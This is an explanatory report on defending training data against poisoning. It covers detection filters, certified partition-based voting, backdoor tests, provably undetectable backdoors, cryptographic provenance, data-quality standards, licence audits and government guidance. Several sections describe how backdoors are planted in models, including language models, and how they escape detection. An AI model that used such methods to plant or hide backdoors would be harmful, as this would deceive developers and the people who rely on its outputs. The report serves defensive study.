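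Tran and colleagues also prove that the method works if the features have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and the squared distance between the average true example and the average false one is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of a label's examples that are false. The required distance is about 11σ when 5 percent of the examples are false and about 24σ when 1 percent are, so the guarantee is harder to obtain for small attacks, which are the easiest to carry out.

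The defender must also guess the maximum number of false examples. The method removes one and a half times that many examples from every label, because the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. With a guess of 250 and ten labels, it discards 3,750 pictures, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

The guess and other settings can determine whether the filter works. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, applied spectral signatures to models that process program code. In two thirds of their test scenarios, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one scenario, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29 percent of the time with better ones. No setting was best everywhere. The share of false examples removed was also a poor guide to whether the attack still worked, so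 the team had to retrain the model to find out.

Some attacks leave hardly any signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that have correct labels and no visible trigger. In the experiment, the filter was applied to the class known to contain the poisoned pictures, which were 100 of 800, and was set to flag 135. For most pairs of classes tested, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures.

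### Comparing records with a small verified set

A filter may do better if someone has already confirmed a few false records. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, which needs 22 verified pictures on CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed to be poisoned.

Twenty-two examples are far too few to train a detector. SAGE instead uses a network trained on a separate collection to place similar pictures close together. It compares every unverified picture with the 22 and calculates

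score = (sum of e^(τs) over the verified poisons) / (sum of e^(τs) over all verified pictures)

Here s is the similarity between the two pictures, at most 1, and τ sets how much more the closest matches count. Suppose τ is 10 and a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all twenty clean pictures. Each poison then counts about 20 times as much as each clean picture, and the score is 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67. SAGE removes pictures that score 0.5 or more.

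The researchers tested SAGE, a defence that removes suspected poisoned pictures from the training set, against three attacks that use correctly labelled pictures to change one chosen decision. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in every setting, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, compared with 15 to 100 percent without a defence. SAGE removed at most 2 percent of the training set, while EPIC, another defence, removed 18 to 40 percent. Of the pictures SAGE removed, 35 to 51 percent were clean. SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

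It did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, though this still cut the attack's success rate from 30 to 10 percent. Four backdoors that had worked about 90 percent of the time still worked 13 to 46 percent of the time.

The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, several times as many as with a balanced set. The method can mistake a class for poisoned data if it has no verified example from that class. Similarly, an office that had verified only claims from small households could mistake large families' genuine claims for false ones.

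Even the first two poisons are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86 percent of such subtle poisons. If 1 percent of a collection is poisoned and inspectors catch 14 percent of the poisons they see, they would have to look at about 1,400 random pictures, on average, to find two. A security incident might expose two sooner, but the defender would then already know about the attack. An attacker could also make the poisons differ from one another, so that finding two would help little in finding the rest. Han and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work.

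### Splitting the data among many models

Unlike these filters, a certified defence gives a guarantee about a particular decision. One such defence, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), leaves false records in the data but limits how many models each one can affect.

A fixed formula turns the content of each record into a number, which assigns the record to one of k groups. For pictures, the formula can add up the pixel values. The developer trains a separate model on each group's records alone. All k models then vote on each new case, and the system returns the answer with the most votes.

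Inserting or deleting one record changes one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose that 100 models judge a claim, with 70 voting "fraud", 20 "genuine" and 10 "refer to a case worker". The worst that a corrupted model can do is switch from "fraud" to "genuine", which narrows the lead of 50 by two. After 24 such switches the vote is 46 to 44, and "fraud" still wins. A 25th makes it 45 to 45, and the result depends on the rule for ties. In general,

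records tolerated = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here that gives (70 − 20 − 1) / 2 = 24.5, so at least 24 inserted or deleted records cannot change the decision.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the formula and every record. It also applies to files that are already poisoned, so if the clerk has inserted no more than 24 records, the decision is the same as clean files would have produced. Changing a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered record may land in another group, so the guarantee covers only 12 changed records. Training must also be exactly repeatable, which requires a fixed order of records and fixed random numbers.

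The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many records can be inserted or deleted with half of the test pictures still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
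| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 German road signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 German road signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method greatly reduces accuracy on photographs. It classified 70 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with about 95 percent for ordinary networks of a different design in Han and colleagues' tests. Its guarantee covers only nine records in 50,000, while the attacks on SAGE used 500.

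The number is small because the guarantee cannot exceed half the number of models. Adding models raises that limit, but each one then learns from fewer records, makes more mistakes and agrees less with the others. At the claims office, ten models would have 20 records each. If the clerk's 20 invented records were spread evenly, each model would get two, and all ten would set their cutoff at 250.

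*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n false examples in a collection of N. If this is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

Levine and Feizi's second method assumes that the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn first from all the pictures without their labels, so it needs very few labelled ones. The vote of 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 was 89 percent accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels.

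A guaranteed decision can still be wrong. If the investigators opened files only on large claims, all 100 models learn the same bias, and because they agree, a bad decision gets a large guarantee.

### Testing a finished model for a backdoor

A customer who buys a finished model may never see its training data. Li and colleagues describe tests for this situation that use full access to the model and a small set of clean examples. For each possible answer, a well-known test called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that answer to every clean picture. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. For example, a mark the size of a sticky note might make a backdoored model read every road sign as a speed limit, while every other answer would require repainting much of the sign.

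Triggers with several parts are harder to find. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted backdoors in language models that responded only when every string in a chosen set appeared in the input, with sets of one to ten strings. Kaneko used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, recorded how the model responded to them, and trained a second model to recognise the trigger condition. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

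TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, began by trying to detect them and later focused more on making them harmless. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), both tasks remain difficult, and robust security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better search tools will not help find some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The firm wants to sell applicants a small change to their applications that guarantees approval.

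In the first construction, the firm can add a hidden check to any model. The check looks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, in minor details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. A bank that can only submit applications and observe the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. Someone who can read the model's code might notice the check.

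A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. The firm uses honest data and the agreed algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. Telling these apart from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution.

The proof therefore depends on that belief, which nobody has proved. It covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on random features and networks with a single hidden layer, and does not extend to deep networks as developers usually train them. Most importantly for data security, the proof assumes that the attacker trains the model. A clerk who can only add records cannot control the algorithm's random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a backdoor planted through data alone would probably be detectable.

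Kaneko's 2026 paper proves that this expectation holds for backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model when to give the planted response. If the model can learn that condition in training, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same procedure. If the condition is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

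Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger was a large number at a secret position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models responded correctly to 86 to 94 percent of new lists, and the defender's models identified the trigger in 85 to 93 percent. In the other version, the trigger depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with the weights kept secret, and neither the attacked models nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

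The proof assumes that the defender already has those labelled examples. A defender who has never seen the trigger won't have them, and Kaneko acknowledges that full access to the model does not necessarily provide them. The proof also excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key, and trainers who tamper with the model or its random numbers.

Another defense is to remove backdoors without first finding them. In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³), so the most common result over many random choices of u is almost certainly correct. An attacker who has corrupted the answer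 for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user never asks the program to add x and y directly.

This works because addition has a known structure. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. There is little reason to think that fraud in benefit claims or the content of photographs follows such a function. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

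### What a failed search is worth

Suppose the office reads 300 of its 10,000 records, chosen at random, and finds none that are false. By the rule of three, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 100 of the records (1 percent) are false. But this assumes that its readers recognise every false record they see. If they miss 86 percent of them, as the inspectors of poisoned pictures did, reading 300 records is equivalent to reading only 42 without error, and the limit rises to about 700 false records.

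Testing the finished model also helps only as far as the test can detect backdoors. Suppose one in 100 models from a supplier has a backdoor, and a test detects 80 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. A model that passes then has about a 0.2 percent chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 percent. If the backdoors are of the undetectable kind, the test flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, so the chance for a model that passes is still 1 percent.

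A detection rate such as 80 percent has to come from experiments with known attacks, and an attacker who has read about those experiments will choose a different attack. A report that a search found no false data is therefore informative only if it also states which attacks the search can detect, how often, and with what settings. With Le and colleagues' filter, one attack either worked fully or was almost harmless, depending only on the settings.

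### Securing the training process

A customer could also demand proof that training followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper discusses cryptographic methods for proving this, using random numbers that the customer supplies or that several parties generate together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training alone. The proof does not help a customer who relies on the supplier to choose the procedure. It also would not expose the clerk's false records, because training on them could still follow the agreed procedure.

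Germany is funding research on both the data and the training through a five-year competition called Robust and Secure Machine Learning. Its agency for innovation in cybersecurity, the Cyberagentur, runs the competition with 25 million euros from the federal government. According to Cyberagentur's *AI training under fire* (2026), the phase on data security ran from December 2024 to November 2025. One research group built a toolkit with new measures for evaluating systems during development. Another explored AI-supported agents that attack and defend vulnerable systems to expose weaknesses, and the third created a framework for modelling threats and verifying systems.

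In January 2026, the same three groups moved on to protecting the training process itself against poisoned data and other manipulation. The agency wants demonstrably robust systems for uses such as energy supply and health care. Its announcement gives no detection rates or guarantees for the tools built so far. At the end of the phase, the agency will evaluate the three groups again and may eliminate some of them.

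## What records of origin and quality checks can establish

Besides searching its data for falsehoods, an office can ask who supplied them and what has happened to them since. The words for the answers are easy to confuse. Applied to the claims office's file of 200 decided claims, they mean different things:

- Provenance is the documented origin of the file and of every change to it.
- Authenticity means that the file really comes from the source it names.
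- Integrity means that nobody has changed the file since a stated moment.
- Data quality is the file's fitness for a particular use.

A file can have one of these properties without the others, so a forged copy of the claims might be accurate in every detail and an authentic one might be useless. Some definitions combine the properties, such as Berghoff and colleagues' definition of integrity as a guarantee that data are complete, correct and free from tampering. That is a sensible goal, but cryptography can check only for tampering.

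### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function calculates a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit in one claim gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the office records the hash when it exports its claims, anyone can recalculate it later to find out whether the file has changed, though not what changed or whether it mattered.

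Someone who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature prevents this. The office calculates the signature from the hash using a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives everyone the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only someone with the private key could have produced it.

An append-only log is a list that people can add entries to but can't remove entries from without detection. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone alters the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Whoever controls the whole log could do that, so an outside party should keep copies of the latest hash.

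Suppose the office sends its 200 claims to a contractor for training. The office exports the file, signs the hash and logs both. The contractor checks the signature and then deletes the claimants' names, which changes the hash just as tampering would. The contractor therefore logs the hash before and after the deletion, along with the program used, so that an auditor can rerun the program and compare the results. The contractor also logs the hash of the file used for training. *SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific data sets, keeps similar records linking each file's hash to the processing steps and the people or systems responsible. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions other tools that use signed records or special hardware to tie the hash of a training set to the finished model.

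The table shows which alterations each method would reveal.

| Alteration | Hash sent with the file | Signed hash | Signed log with outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disk error changes one amount after export | yes | yes | yes |
| An outsider replaces both the file and its hash | no | yes | yes |
| A clerk who has the private key replaces the file after export | no | no | yes |
| The contractor deletes some large claims along with the names | no | no | yes, if an auditor reruns the step |
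| A clerk enters 20 invented claims before export | no | no | no |
| A claimant lies on the form | no | no | no |

In the last two rows, the data were false before there was a file to hash.

### A known source and an unchanged file

It is tempting to conclude that if the source is known and the file is unchanged, the data are sound. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, comes close to this when he describes securing provenance as proving that training data are "clean, verified, and auditable". Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

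1. The file comes from the source it names.
2. Nobody has changed it since the source signed it.
3. What the source recorded was true.
4. The recorded cases represent those that the system will decide.
5. The labels measure what the system is supposed to decide, and they are still right.

Signatures and hashes support only the first two. Each of the others can fail while every cryptographic check succeeds.

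If the head of the office signs the file without noticing the 20 claims for 700 each that the clerk invented, the contractor receives an authentic, unaltered file, and the cutoff still moves from 200 to 250. The signature may even do harm, because a contractor who would have questioned 20 identical claims in a stranger's file might accept them from a government office.

If an agency's staff omit likely appeals from its database to meet a target, a system trained on the resulting file will learn that the agency's decisions almost always stand. This can happen even when every record in the file is true, the file's signature is valid, and the agency is trustworthy in most respects.

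A web page can mislead even when its owners are honest. If a vandal times a false edit to land in the official copy of an encyclopedia, that copy still comes from the encyclopedia and will always match its recorded hash. If editors correct the article an hour later, the corrected text will not match, so the integrity check will accept the false version and reject the true one.

Stronger cryptography does not fill these gaps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a paper on mathematical proofs that a training run followed the agreed steps, calls such proofs "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

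If a source's earlier files proved accurate, its next file is more likely to be accurate than one from an unknown source. This confidence comes from someone having compared the earlier files with the facts. A signature only confirms that the new file comes from the same source.

Records of origin are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. If the clerk confesses and the log shows who entered each claim, the office can remove the clerk's entries and refit the cutoff, which returns to about 200. Without the log, it would have to recheck all 220 claims. The log can't show which of the clerk's entries were invented, so the office must either investigate them or discard the genuine ones too.

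### What a datasheet adds

The selective agency's file would be less misleading if it came with a description of how staff chose the records. In 2021, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set should have a datasheet, as electronic components do. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a datasheet covers the data set's purpose and contents, how the data were collected, processed and labelled, which uses are suitable or unsuitable, and who distributes and maintains the data set. The same work recommends that organisations refuse to register any training set without a datasheet.

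For the claims office, the most valuable line might be "Investigators opened files only on large claims." It tells a contractor that the file contains few small frauds, which the contractor could not learn from a hash or signature. But the line helps only if its author knows about the habit and is willing to write it down. A dishonest clerk will not list the invented claims, and staff who are hiding likely appeals are unlikely to mention it.

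Datasheets are also hard to combine. A developer who trains on hundreds of data sets would have to merge hundreds of documents written for human readers. Mahari, Chen and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates a searchable list of each data set's sources, creators and licences (*The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a template from a September 2025 draft standard, which may make such documents more uniform.

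### Measuring quality at the claims office

Quality measures put numbers on some of the properties that a datasheet describes in words. The main international standard on data quality for learned systems is the ISO/IEC 5259 series. Its second part (ISO, 2024) covers more than twenty characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness and representativeness. Estonia's standards body also lists it as a European standard (EVS, 2025).

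Most of the measures are simple ratios (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*). The office divides the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. The table below uses invented figures to show how the office might do this for 200 claims with ten fields each. The last row compares shares instead.

| Property | What the office compares | Result |
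|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of form | Amounts that are valid numbers | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Accuracy of content | Amounts in a checked sample that match the receipts | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Completeness of fields | Fields that are filled in | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) |
| Completeness of records | Claims with no empty field | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Consistency | Claims whose listed expenses add up to the total | 190 of 200 (95%) |
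| Timeliness | Claims that reached the files within 30 days of the expense | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Representativeness | Large families' share of genuine claims, on file and in reality | 5% against 20% |

The two completeness scores differ because the 40 empty fields are spread over 40 different claims. Jung and colleagues found a similar gap in a real table of hospital data, where 98.7 percent of fields were filled but only 83.3 percent of records were complete. An office that reports "completeness" without naming the measure can pick whichever figure is higher.

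The standards often do not specify how to carry out the hardest step. For example, the formula for accuracy of form counts valid values, but the standard does not explain how to identify them. Jung and colleagues wrote software that learns to identify them from clean reference data, and tested it by damaging part of the hospital table. When they replaced half of the text values with other values from the same column, the score for accuracy of form fell by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most completeness scores did not change. Dividing half of the numbers by 100 had no effect on a check that values lay within the normal range.

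Other measures were much better at detecting the swapped values. One had learned which columns go together, such as postcode and city, and its score fell by 0.89. Another used a language model to judge whether each value made sense in its record, and its score fell by 0.57. These results are encouraging for accidental errors, which the experiment imitated by choosing values at random. But somebody who invents a whole record can make its fields agree with one another. The software also needs clean reference data. If that data already includes the clerk's claims, 700 will look normal.

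False records can raise a data quality score. The clerk's 20 invented claims have no empty fields, so they increase the share of fields that are filled in from 98 to 98.2 percent.

An organisation can also have its data management certified. SGS's *ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification* describes the third part of the series as setting requirements for the management process. An office could follow every required procedure and still have no records of large families.

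### Full fields and missing cases

If the office filled in its 40 empty fields, completeness would reach 100 percent, but the file would contain no new kinds of claim. Field completeness is measured only on the claims the office has, so it does not measure coverage, which depends on claims the office may never have received.

Making the records more complete can make the data less representative. Large families have more people to list, so they may be more likely to leave a field blank. If the office deletes all 40 incomplete claims, the share of complete records rises from 80 to 100 percent, but claims from the few large families in the file may disappear.

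The standard definition of completeness covers more than empty fields. As *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) quotes it, data should have values for all expected attributes "and related entity instances", which would include claims that ought to be on file. One ISO measure partly checks for this by counting how many of the expected occurrences of each value are present. If the office expects 20 large families among 100 genuine claims and finds none, its data score at most 80 percent. But if the office takes the expected number from older files that the same investigators compiled, it will expect no large families and the data will score 100 percent.

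Representativeness has the same difficulty, and Jung and colleagues classify ISO's measure of it as one that software cannot calculate without expert judgement. Someone must first name the target population, which the final draft of the standard (ISO, 2024) defines as the population "to which inferences are to be made". The result depends on that choice, because the office's file perfectly represents the claims that its investigators choose to open but is a poor representation of all future claimants.

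### How often anyone documents the origin

Most audits of documentation have looked at licences, which set the terms for reusing data. A licence doesn't show whether the data are true, but it has legal consequences. If even licences get lost when people copy and repackage data, records of how the data were collected are probably lost at least as often.

Mahari and colleagues examined 1,858 text data sets that developers use to fine-tune language models. Three popular hosting sites gave no licence for 69 to 72 percent of them. After experts traced each data set back to its creators, the figure fell to 30 percent. The experts found a licence for about two thirds of the data sets that one site, GitHub, listed without one, so much of the information existed but had not been passed on with the data. The sites also listed terms that were too permissive for 16 to 29 percent of the data sets.

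*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the initiative's update, covered 3,916 data sets from 659 organisations. Only a quarter of the text data sets had licences that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8 percent of the text carried such a restriction from at least one of its sources. A user who read only a data set's own licence would usually have missed the restriction.

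More recent audits followed data into finished software. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined data sets with common permissive licences on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Of these data sets, 96.5 percent lacked the text of the licence they named. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, then traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a data set through a model to an application. In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. One popular language model, used in 1,656 applications, carries a permissive label, but nine of its 21 declared training sets have no licence.

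These chains include only the 7.1 percent of models on the site whose publishers declare their training data. Other documentation is incomplete too. Erfan and colleagues generated a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of ingredients, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every list contained all the required fields, but many had little or nothing about things such as the model's limitations and responsible use.

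Large companies disclose little as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores leading developers out of 100, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, so the lower average doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

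### The cost of tracing web pages and machine-written data

Better documentation would take a lot of work. For the first provenance audit, volunteers read about 500 academic papers to find where the text had come from, and legal experts reviewed the licences. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave most of this work to AI agents, which read papers, web pages and project descriptions, and referred doubtful findings to human experts. Starting from 83 data sets, the agents found 430, connected by 971 links.

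The search also uncovered faults that the data sets' descriptions did not mention. Nineteen of the 83 data sets contained questions from tests that developers use to evaluate models. One held about 38 percent of the questions in a mathematics test. The record of origin shows that its creators inherited these questions from other data sets. A model trained on them would get a misleadingly high score on the test.

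Tracing a few hundred data sets is much easier than tracing the pages of a web collection. Software can quickly record the address and date of every page, but establishing who wrote a page and whether it is true takes longer. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 false pages in a collection of a billion. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to check about 12 million random pages for a 95 percent chance of seeing one of the false ones. At a minute a page, that is 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work for one person.

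Banerjee and Aarne argue that automatic filters cannot solve the problem at this scale, because even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poisoned data to matter. They also want better ways to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. This could reduce the work, since investigators would look only for the records behind a known fault. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more tractable than finding all false data in advance, but still an open problem.

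Machine-written data have a longer history to trace. If the office asks a language model to invent claims from large families, the claims come from the model, whose answers depend on training data that its developer has probably not disclosed. Often it is unclear even which model was used. In the 2024 audit, the most common generator of synthetic data sets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15 percent. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which examines artificial speech, argues that researchers cannot properly study how an item affected a model if they have discarded the record of how the item was generated.

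A record of origin may matter more for machine-written text than for other data. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoned data sets that look harmless and escape detection even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is meant to achieve. Even if inspecting the text reveals nothing, a developer who knows which model wrote it can remove that model's output once someone has reason to distrust the model. The origin is easy to record when the text is generated but hard to reconstruct later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that a model used to infer a missing origin may make things up.

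### Checking who is missing without recording who people are

Some checks of representativeness need information that people have good reason to keep private. The office can't tell whether newcomers are missing from its files unless it knows which claimants are newcomers. If it never records this, it protects them from misuse of the information but can't discover whether its system treats them badly. The Swedish agencies that rarely compared outcomes between ethnic groups were in this position. ISO's list of quality characteristics includes both representativeness and identifiability, and an office that collects better evidence of representativeness may make its claimants easier to identify.

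The office could ask claimants to state their origin voluntarily, but those who distrust it most may be the least likely to answer, which would introduce a new selection bias. It could also guess origin from postcodes. Suppose newcomers make up 10 percent of all claimants, and the guess is right 80 percent of the time for newcomers and for everyone else. The office would then correctly label 8 percent of claimants as newcomers, wrongly label another 18 percent as newcomers, and conclude that newcomers make up 26 percent. In a file with no newcomers, the same method would find 20 percent, so the file would seem to contain most of the newcomers it should.

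A better arrangement is for a separate body, such as a statistics office, to hold the sensitive information and return only totals for each group. This works well for large groups, but a total for a small group can identify someone. For example, a table that shows one newcomer of a certain age in a village describes a particular person. Statisticians therefore often suppress small numbers before releasing a table.

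An estimate of coverage depends on the smallest groups. In the office's 10,000 records, 300 kinds of claim appeared exactly once, which gave an estimate that 3 percent of new claims would be of an unseen kind. Those 300 claimants are also the easiest to identify. If, to protect them, the office removes every kind with fewer than five claims before it gives the file to an auditor, no kind appears exactly once, and the auditor's estimate falls to zero.

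The office could instead calculate the 3 percent itself and pass on only that figure, which identifies nobody. The auditor would then have to trust the office's arithmetic. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes cryptographic methods that could remove this need by certifying statistical properties of a data set without revealing the records. These methods would prove that the figure matches the office's file, but someone would still have to check with the claimants, their landlords or their employers whether the entries are true.

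## What government strategies, guidance and laws ask for

Several governments now ask for checks that an office can also make on its own initiative, such as logging its data and measuring their quality. National strategies set goals, guidance turns some of them into steps, and an EU law will make some of those steps compulsory from December 2027.

### Goals in national strategies

Norway's 2020 AI strategy illustrates incomplete data with pictures of dogs. The Norwegian Government's *Trustworthy AI* explains that if every dog in the training pictures is playing with a ball, an algorithm may treat any picture without a ball as not showing a dog. The strategy calls this selection bias. The claims office had the same problem when all the renters in its small table were also self-employed. The strategy adds that data can reflect old conventions, as when a set of pictures shows more women than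 men at a kitchen sink, and calls for discriminatory bias to be removed during data collection where possible.

The Norwegian Government's AI strategy recommends that organisations find out which data they hold, what the data mean and what they use them for. It also recommends metadata that describe each field. Its chapter on data, *A good basis for AI*, illustrates the need with the word "income", which means different things under different Norwegian rules. If an office trained a system on one agency's income figures and then gave it another's, the input data would be biased even though both agencies had recorded income correctly.

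Many organisations will buy AI as a service instead of building it. Under the strategy, they should consider integrity, accountability and traceability when they do. The strategy also calls for risk assessments to allow for error and manipulation, because either can sometimes do far more damage in an AI system than in ordinary software. Manipulation could mean false training records, an altered input or tampering with the model, and the strategy does not distinguish between them.

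Norway's government also wants people to give each piece of information to the state only once, with agencies sharing it through quality-assured registers. This saves people and agencies work and gives the state a reason to keep the registers accurate. But a false entry reaches every agency that uses the register, and those agencies may have no separate record that would expose it.

The Austrian Federal Government (2021) wants developers to get quality-assured data from a single contact point. For machine learning in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, its strategy calls for checking how a system was created and why it made a particular decision. However, the government commits only to "examine concepts for auditing AI systems".

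Austria's strategy comes closer than Norway's to addressing falsified data. It refers to "a risk of errors and deliberate manipulation" in developing and using AI, and calls for security standards to extend to training data. But the commitment that follows is to raise awareness of manipulation by AI systems, such as deepfakes (convincing fake pictures or recordings). That awareness would not prevent an office from training a system on claims a clerk had invented.

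The Swiss Federal Administration's strategy *Use of AI systems in the Federal Administration*, in force since March 2025, sets 12 goals. One is to evaluate generative models, such as those behind chatbots, and decide on requirements like traceability, mainly for their training data, techniques and algorithms. The strategy commits the administration to data and information security in general but does not mention manipulated training data or inputs. An appendix lists goals that the administration discussed but did not prioritise. Two of these would help anyone checking a system's data: a comprehensive overview of the AI systems the administration uses or plans to use, and a secure test environment with test data.

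In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* calls for research on securing AI systems from "cybersecurity and data vulnerabilities" and on finding anomalies in data. It also describes a lack of representative data in fields such as health care. As a research plan, it sets no requirements for agencies that already use learned systems. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses attacks more directly. It names data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) as threats that AI systems in safety-critical and homeland-security uses should be able to detect.

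### Ten steps for securing data

Guidance is more useful than a strategy to staff who have to decide what to check. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA published in May 2025 with other agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, covers three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. It recommends ten steps to organisations that use AI:

1. Use reliable sources and record where the data came from.
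2. Use hashes to check that nobody has altered the data in storage or transit.
3. Sign the original data, and have each person who revises them sign the revision.
4. Process the data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify the data by sensitivity and restrict access to them.
6. Encrypt the data.
7. Store them on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details.
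9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Repeat the risk assessment regularly.

Only step 1 directly concerns whether the data are true. Steps 2 to 9 protect whatever the office has already collected, which would include the clerk's 20 invented claims. Signed revisions would at least show who had entered those claims.

The rest of the guidance deals with particular attacks. To guard against attackers who buy expired web domains, it recommends that publishers of image collections attach a hash to every item and that users discard any download that does not match. It also suggests copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding edits for review before releasing an official copy, to guard against people who time false edits to land in that copy. Reviewers may still miss subtle edits, according to the guidance.

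Pages collected from the open web have no trusted original to compare with. The guidance therefore suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by using a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. But the rule also discards true material that appears on only one site, so it removes rare cases first and lowers coverage. The guidance says that organisations that cannot check such data should not use them until some infrastructure for establishing trust exists.

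The guidance also recommends removing duplicates, which would work well against a careless clerk. If the office keeps only one of the 20 identical claims for 700, its average for genuine claims falls from 200 to about 106 and its cutoff from 250 to about 203. A clerk who expected this would vary the amounts, dates and expenses. Software can also look for near-duplicates, but looser matching will merge more of the honest claims.

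The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the false examples when there are few of them. This works at the claims office, where 20 invented claims among 10,000 genuine ones would move the cutoff by less than 1. The advice is doubtful for backdoors in language models, because in experiments published five months after the guidance, 250 false documents were enough to create a backdoor at every model size tested.

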